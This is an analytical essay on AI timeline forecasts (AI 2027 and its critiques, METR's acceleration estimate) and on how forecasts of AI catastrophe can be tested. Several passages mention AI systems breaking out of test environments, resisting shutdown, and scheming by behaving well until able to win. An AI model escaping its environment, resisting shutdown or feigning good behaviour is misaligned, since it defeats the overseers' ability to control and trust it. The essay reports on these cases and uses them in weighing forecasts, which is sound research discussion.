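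Kokotajlo's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and Lifland's was 2030. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers later compared the group's old mode, or most likely year, with a new median, and so overstated how far the group had pushed back its forecast. The complaint is fair, but the group should have expected this mistake because it put its most likely year in the title and its medians in the notes.

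### titotal's critique

The most thorough criticism of the model came in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code and objected most strongly to the faster curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by early 2029, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026.

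The result is very sensitive to the 10%, which nobody had measured but the original model treated as exact. The caption of a graph on the website gave 15%, which would shorten the 45 months to 30. Lifland later preferred 8%, which would lengthen them to 56.

titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly. Run backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. With only 11 data points, very different curves fit equally well. titotal drew two that were almost indistinguishable over the past, one of which reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from under a year away to never.

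The graph the authors had been sharing was not an output of the model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted new AI systems on it and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast.

### The authors' answer

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes, and answered titotal in full in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The model's poor fit to the past came largely from a bug. The model assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. Halfway between those two points, the code gave a speed of 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and add it to the baseline of 1, which gives 1.87.

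Fixing this bug moved the median date back by nine months. All the corrections together, including those that titotal and Johnson had prompted and a few small ones by the authors, moved the median from the simpler version with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The authors defended the faster curve. An AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since the horizon is defined by what people can do. If such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They answered the nanosecond objection by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the argument for faster doublings depends on how capable the AI already is.

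That is a good answer about nanoseconds. But the argument for an infinite horizon does not show when growth speeds up or by how much, so it cannot support a figure of 10% from 2025 onwards. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. This counts against a constant rate since 2019, but a single jump to a faster trend could explain the results as well as a steadily steepening curve could.

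The authors also argued that a flawed model is better than "vibes" alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The authors' main claim still stands after the corrections, because a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is more than enough to make that year worth planning for. But the model was much less precise than it appeared. Readers who saw 55% in April 2025 could not have known that nearly half of it came from errors and choices that the authors would soon revise.

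### The authors grade themselves

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the story with actual events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the story, so 50% means progress is taking twice as long. Their overall figure was about 65%, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

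AI 2027's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Groups of different sizes can easily cause such a gap. If one group held ten predictions at 90% and another held one at 20%, the average would be 55% by group and 84% by prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the average by group was the better measure and put the lower number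 in their headline, which is some evidence of good faith.

The forecast's apparent accuracy also depends on which version of it is compared with the data, and ranges from almost exactly right to about 50% too fast. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve on the website, which an error had made too steep in 2025.

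The authors also had to estimate some outcomes themselves. Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research inside a company, and they marked that prediction as behind pace mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. They published their spreadsheet, so others can check their choices, but an independent grader would still be better.

*AI 2027 Update* was published by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own, later dates to the original project. FutureSearch finds many parallels between the story and real events, some closer than others. One specific match concerns hacking. In the story, training an AI to code also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning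 and autonomy. FutureSearch also draws a loose parallel between the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines employees sympathetic to AI safety. A long, detailed story will produce loose resemblances like this whatever happens. FutureSearch acknowledges that it cannot measure how many details came true.

### How the dates moved

The forecasters have used four milestones since 2025. A superhuman coder matches the best engineers in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software staff. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates in the table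 are medians, except in the last row. A dash means the published updates used here give no figure.

| Milestone and forecaster | April 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, FutureSearch | 2032 | – | – | 2031 | – | – |
| AGI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 | – | – |
| AGI, Lifland | 2031 | 2035 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 | – | – |
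| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | – | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | – | – | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| SAR, all authors of the November update | – | – | – | – | – | "likely" in 2027 |

During 2025 the dates moved later, because the forecasters corrected their model and found progress slightly slower than they had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) began moving them earlier again. METR's measurements had improved and new models continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long AI time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that second change brings the date forward by about six months,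 a third of his total shift. It rested on his judgement of one model's performance, which readers can't check as they can METR's data.

By August the group had a new method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated how much AI speeds up programmers and extended the trend. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Two other methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging, and they felt "somewhat more confident". They also raised their estimate of how fast events were moving to 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

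### METR's estimate of the acceleration

That confidence lasted less than three months. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

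The main measurement was Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure across all developers was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

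Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore read the judgement of a careful organisation but see only part of the evidence behind it.

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the story's schedule. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expected a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

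An estimate this uncertain should not simply replace a forecast that gave such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. If METR were ten times as likely to report what it did with a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one, a prior of 4% would rise to about 29%. Reaching 80% would require a ratio of about a hundred, and METR's estimate is probably not such strong evidence, because METR thought the total speed-up could be 1.3.

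The surprise gave the authors good reason to go further than this arithmetic suggests, because it was also evidence that their model was wrong, which made its 4% less trustworthy. They also reached similar dates by other methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from AI, gave a SAR by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. But much of this evidence comes from one company, so the methods could all be wrong together, as the three methods used in August apparently were.

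### Updating, or avoiding a verdict

Kokotajlo and Lifland's supporters can point out that the forecasters state numbers, pay critics, publish their errors and move their dates earlier or later when the evidence changes. A sceptic can reply that a forecast is never tested if its date moves every few months. One sceptic wrote in *My AI predictions for 2027* of looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, and was told that the forecasters all expected superhuman coders later than that. The reply was accurate, but it shows why the title irritates people. The early date draws attention to the story, and the forecasters can cite their later medians in their defence if that date passes.

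The direction of the revisions can help decide between these readings. Carlsmith's discussion of his own estimate showed that people who expect to become more worried should already be more worried. Likewise, if readers could reliably predict that the next revision would postpone the date, the forecasters should have postponed it already. Repeated postponement from 2028 to 2030, then 2032, then 2034, would therefore suggest a bias towards early dates. The 2025 revisions looked like the start of such a pattern, but the 2026 revisions broke it.

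Medians are an imperfect guide here, though. Someone who always gives a 10% chance to the next year, as long as nothing has happened yet, has a median about six and a half years away, so their median date moves back a year every year even though their view of AI never changes. The probability of a fixed event by a fixed date is a better measure, because it should not drift predictably. Lifland's version of the model gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave 30%. He and his co-authors now think a more demanding milestone, a SAR, will probably arrive by then.

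Kokotajlo's longer record hints at a different fault, which is that he revises his forecast too little each time and has to revise it again. His median date for AGI, partly reconstructed from old statements, moved earlier in four steps, from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022. It then moved later in four steps, to the end of 2030, and earlier again in April 2026. This is weak evidence, because if each of the nine moves were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes of direction would still occur about one time in seven.

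The errors in the original model are more worrying for its authors. Correcting them moved the median more than two years later, and the error in the website's curve also exaggerated near-term progress. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, some of the large ones should have made the dates too late. Part of the explanation is that critics were presumably looking harder for errors that made the dates too early. The authors may also have checked less carefully when the output matched their expectations. In November 2026 the error was in the opposite direction, so the record is stronger evidence that the ranges were too narrow than that the forecasts had a consistent bias towards early dates.

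If 2028 begins without a SAR or a deliberate slowdown, the November forecast's authors will have been wrong about something they all called likely. But it will be hard to agree on whether a SAR exists. The definition depends on a choice between all of a company's AI and the best human researchers in the world, which no company is likely to face, and companies may redact the evidence needed to decide. The authors could make this easier by naming, before the end of 2027, public observations that they would accept as showing they were wrong.

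### Whether the forecast only describes company plans

Recht argues that the scenarios in *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and investors, and that they are performance targets for companies with trillions of dollars to spend. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts". This objection would apply even if every date proved right, because it takes little foresight to predict that companies will do what they have announced.

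He is partly right, because companies can buy some of what the story predicts. They decide how many data centres to build, and growth in computing power was mostly on pace in the February grades. A forecaster with friends at the companies could have learned of those plans without any theory of intelligence. But the one possible exception to that growth being on pace was the size of the largest training run, which companies also control directly. Revenue was higher than predicted, although companies could not decide what customers would pay. They could not choose their test scores either, and scores on SWE-bench Verified were well below the prediction even though every leading company was trying to raise them.

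Company plans often fail or run late, so predicting which ones will succeed, and when, takes some skill. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that some company researchers they respected expected automated AI research sooner than the two of them did, but that they gave such claims only a little weight. Their median dates were later than Anthropic's, which suggests they were not just copying its targets.

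Recht's argument also doesn't cover the events that nobody planned. Anthropic says in its account of Mythos Preview that it did not set out to train a model to hack, and no company wanted its agents to break out of test environments. Recht writes that the companies want a machine god that will either kill people or keep them as pets, but he offers no evidence that they want either. The unplanned events are the most relevant to catastrophe, and *AI 2027* deserves more credit for anticipating them than for predicting OpenAI's revenue.

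If Recht is right about the rest, the forecast becomes more believable, because trillions of dollars are behind it. The outcome it predicts also becomes easier to prevent, because people can change a plan. The forecasters acknowledge this by making their November forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown and then calling for one.

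## Testing forecasts of extinction before the deadline

The AI Futures Project's latest dates can be checked at the end of 2027. A forecast that gives a 50% chance of extinction within ten years can't be checked this way until the decade is over. People who want to judge it sooner tend to point out that everyone is still alive, which is evidence against the forecast, but any one year of survival provides surprisingly little.

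Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%, and each assumes the risk stays constant from year to year. The pessimist then gives humanity a 93.3% chance of surviving any one year, and the optimist gives it 99.9%. Each year of survival therefore favours the optimist by a factor of 1.07. Nine years favour the optimist by a factor of 1.85, so a reader who began undecided would then be 65% confident in the optimist. If the pessimist kept renewing the same forecast, it would take about 44 years of survival to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the optimist's favour.

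Even this overstates how much survival shows, because most worried forecasters don't spread the risk evenly over time. Hubinger, for example, ties the risk to the arrival of superintelligence. If the pessimist puts the whole 50% in the last two years of the decade, eight safe years very slightly favour the *pessimist*, because only the optimist assigned any risk to those years, and that risk was small.

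### Estimates that debate did not move

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament at least used clear definitions. An AI catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
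|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But if humanity survives to the end of 2030, the odds that the superforecasters were right rather than the experts will rise by a factor of only 1.0002, because both groups thought survival almost certain.

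The median expert, across all fields, gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about how fragile the world is, which evidence about AI won't settle. Despite their disagreement about AI, experts and superforecasters both gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

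Four months of argument changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

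The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it is much more capable. Some participants blamed the format. One doubted that anyone changes their mind in a slow comment thread, and another recalled waiting over a week for feedback and forgetting the question before it came.

### Whether accurate forecasters worry less

The organisers had hoped that short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far they have not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined whether forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers correlated with their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

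In the tournament, the people who forecast the short run best were no less worried about AI than the others. This weakens the argument, often made by sceptics, that people with proven forecasting skill are not very worried. Worried experts can cite their better forecasts of AI benchmarks, but accuracy over all the questions doesn't support their view of extinction either.

The result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to forecasting extinction. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the groups' scores were so close that there was little difference in skill to compare with their estimates of risk. Luck also hides real relationships. If luck accounted for four-fifths of the variation in people's scores and skill for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low estimates of risk would show up as about 0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone would produce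 a correlation at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve, so the organisers could easily have missed the relationship.

A reader of the institute's announcement noted that some of the strongest performers in Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, including Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, estimate higher risks from AI than the average superforecaster does. The reader admitted that this evidence was a handful of cases, picked after noticing that they agreed with the reader's own view.

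### Paying people to predict one another

For questions due after 2030, the organisers could not wait for the outcomes before rewarding forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. The hope is that someone who understands a question well will also know what other careful people conclude about it. The institute cites evidence that people who score well this way are also more accurate on short-range questions, but says nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

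The high scorers tended to give lower probabilities of extinction by AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts.

One possible reason, unrelated to insight into AI, is that everyone assumes other people think roughly as they do. The people nearest the group's median would then predict it best, and the superforecasters' median was low. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the top scorers were well below both groups' medians. But the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. The institute notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know one another's opinions.

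A participant who believed the risk was 20%, and knew that superforecasters would say about 0.4%, could report both numbers and score very well. The method has the advantage of leaving that person free to be honest, but the score would not show whether 20% or 0.4% is closer to the truth.

### Questions that might divide the two sides

A more direct approach is to look for near-term events whose outcome would change people's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 22 people spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 looking for such events. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

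Both the sceptics and the worried group estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which humanity stayed below a million people, or world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Nobody will be able to score the collapse outcome, because it takes a million years to confirm. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, which came from outside the discussion.

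One of the best questions they found was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried person, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Agents have since broken out of test environments, but that alone does not settle the question, because a yes requires all three abilities.

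Rosenberg and colleagues gave two examples of an informative question. In the first, a worried person who puts the risk at 25% gives some event a 20% chance. Their estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. In the second, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% also gives an event a 20% chance, and their estimate rises to 3.37% if it happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative, but the questions usually differed between the groups. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which take up much of the public argument, would have changed neither group's estimates much.

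A disagreement this large could have been one that 2030 would settle. Two people might agree that catastrophe has a 25% chance if a certain event happens by 2030 and a 0.1% chance otherwise, but one gives the event an 80% chance and the other gives it 1%. Their estimates of catastrophe would be about 20% and 0.35%, almost as far apart as the real groups' were, yet they would agree in 2030 whether or not the event happened. The study's participants mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030.

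Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore largely reflects their expectation that the world will change slowly. Fast progress on benchmarks does not refute it, because the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century and thought people would stay in charge long afterwards.

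One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs longer arguments than someone who can say it has never happened before. Another agreed that this was probably right but replied that a long argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably a bad one. Both can be right, and the study cannot show how good the worried group's arguments were.

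Forecasters may be able to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build branching networks of linked questions, in which each answer changes the probability of the next event. The XPT also has more questions due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but only on the speed of progress.

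### Smaller disasters

Forecasts of disasters that leave most people alive can be scored. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

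This forecast is useful, but its outcome won't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are right about extinction, because the superforecasters think the smaller disaster is at least as likely as the experts do. People also disagree about what such a disaster would mean. Some LEAP forecasters thought that warning events would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Someone who agrees might lower their p(doom) after a bad accident in 2029, while someone who took the accident as proof that nobody can control these systems would raise theirs.

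Some forecasts will be tested sooner. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one area would be about 85%. If they all depended on the same hidden cause, it could be as low as 10%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the experts' estimates if the risks were independent, but very weak evidence if they shared a cause.

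Natural pandemics that kill more than a million people have a historical base rate, while AI disasters on that scale do not. Samotsvety (2024) gave a 22% chance of such a pandemic within ten years. Four occurred in the past century, which implies a chance of about 34% per decade, so readers can see how far the forecasters departed from the base rate and ask them why.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes leaving probability aside for now. The American government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the cost of a given attack on a power grid without knowing how likely the attack is, and may learn which losses it could not pay. The exercise does not make sense for extinction, because nobody would be alive to make a claim.

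### LEAP's estimates and the AI forecasters

LEAP's experts also estimated the risk of catastrophes on the XPT's scale, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared their estimates with forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which language models estimate the same kind of risk.

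| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those of the XPT's AI experts four years earlier, even though AI has become more capable since. This does not show that experts have become less worried, because the panels are different. About 42% of the XPT's experts, across all its subjects, had been to an effective altruism meetup.

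The two middle rows are more useful for testing people because they record in advance the higher estimate the median expert would give if AI advances quickly. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If that happens by 2030, an expert who gave the median answers should raise their estimate of catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to about 5%, or explain why they haven't. The XPT's superforecasters made a similar commitment in a survey after the tournament, when they raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070.

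The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly AI-generated forecasts of AI catastrophe, which it defines as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. It uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of AI ability, with no more than one from each family. The first four were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and AIRO reports the median. The median probability of a catastrophe within twelve months was 0.01%. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). AIRO also covers smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and those forecasts may eventually get a proper test.

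The main reason to take these models' forecasts seriously is that AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on the ordinary questions in ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its adjustment for comparing them with newer systems' predictions grows less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more strongly. The company, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the matter, says that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also thinks that many of the questions depend more on looking up data than on judgement.

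The best objection to using ForecastBench here is that forecasters can copy market prices. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows the forecaster the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines every forecaster with enough settled market questions to test. By 11 August, 442 of them had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. No trustworthy market price exists for the end of civilisation, so a model that has learned to start from the price will have to start from something else, which may well be other people's p(doom) estimates from the web.

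Language models may also be especially weak at forecasting the kind of process that AI risk involves. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of forecasts for later days. A public health intervention then ended the growth. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between ability and accuracy, but they did better (+0.61) when the growth was linear and carried the same risk of a sudden drop. The same reversal appeared in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

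The better models identified the accelerating curve and raised the top of their ranges to match. One of these models' forecasts, for Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them but still extended the trend, giving central estimates about seven million times too high. Scoring yes-or-no answers against a single threshold, as most forecasting benchmarks do, did not reveal these errors.

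AIRO concerns the probability of an event, so the result does not transfer directly. But a forecast of AI catastrophe also depends on whether a fast-growing process continues or stops, and a good benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about that. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress itself, which counts against concluding that AIRO's 6% is too high. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

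Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO relies on conditional questions when it estimates that faster progress over six months would make catastrophe by 2030 1.42 times as likely. For now, AIRO is most defensible as a way to see how the forecasts of several well-informed models change with the news. The gap between 1.5% and 7.5% is a good reason not to read much into the median.

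### Why bets and markets price extinction badly

Members of the movement like to settle arguments with bets. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In a bet like this the pessimist has to receive the money first, because he could not collect it after the world ended.

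Nobody can infer a probability of doom from the terms of the bet, even though they look like a 50% forecast. One reason is that the bet is also a loan. Repaying $200 on $100 after 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5%. A borrower who could earn nothing on the $100 would need a credence in doom above 50% to take the deal, but one who could earn 5% a year after inflation would need only about 6%. Caplan also had to trust Yudkowsky to pay up in 2030, and Yudkowsky said, at least half in jest, that he hoped to make use of Caplan's habit of winning his bets.

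Prediction markets have the same problem. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct in 2036 is worthless to every buyer, however likely they think extinction is. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth as much as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same day, because the bond is also useless if humanity is extinct. The contract's price therefore adds no information to the bond's price.

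But the bond's price may reveal something. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer soon. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract lenders. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and γ is how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about seven percentage points to the rate. A 10% chance would add about one point, and a 1% chance a tenth of a point. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish judged that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either AI-driven extinction or an AI-driven boom in the coming decades.

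The argument works reasonably well against the idea that investors as a whole expect imminent extinction. It can't show whether they put the probability at 1% or 5%, since real interest rates move by half a point for many ordinary reasons. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because expecting extinction and expecting rapid growth both push rates up. And investors have little reason to correct prices that ignore extinction, since someone who bets on higher rates profits only if other people become worried early enough for the winnings to be spent.

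### Whether theories of doom predict anything before doom

In the XPT, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. This gives some support to critics who often complain that people who forecast doom predict nothing that anyone could observe before it happens. But the same complaint applies to the sceptics, because if both groups expect the same next few years, what happens in those years can't show that the sceptics' theory is better.

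Whether the complaint is fair also depends on the theory. In the version where AI turns on humanity suddenly, a system clever enough to win would behave well until it could. Both sides therefore expect good behaviour, so it can't reassure anyone very much. A person can hold this view consistently, but if misbehaviour in tests would raise their credence in extinction, its absence has to lower it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, sees a 30% chance that serious misbehaviour will turn up within two years, and would go to 35% if it did. They must then fall to about 13.6% if it doesn't, because their expected future credence has to equal their present one. Someone who counts scheming as confirmation but dismisses obedience as clever scheming is breaking this rule.

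Other versions do predict things in advance. Omohundro expected capable systems to seek resources and resist being switched off, and the agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 partly confirmed his prediction. The worried participants in the 2023 study told Rosenberg and colleagues that they would be less worried if, by 2030, no evaluator had found a system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. If none has been found by then, anyone can ask them how much less worried they are.

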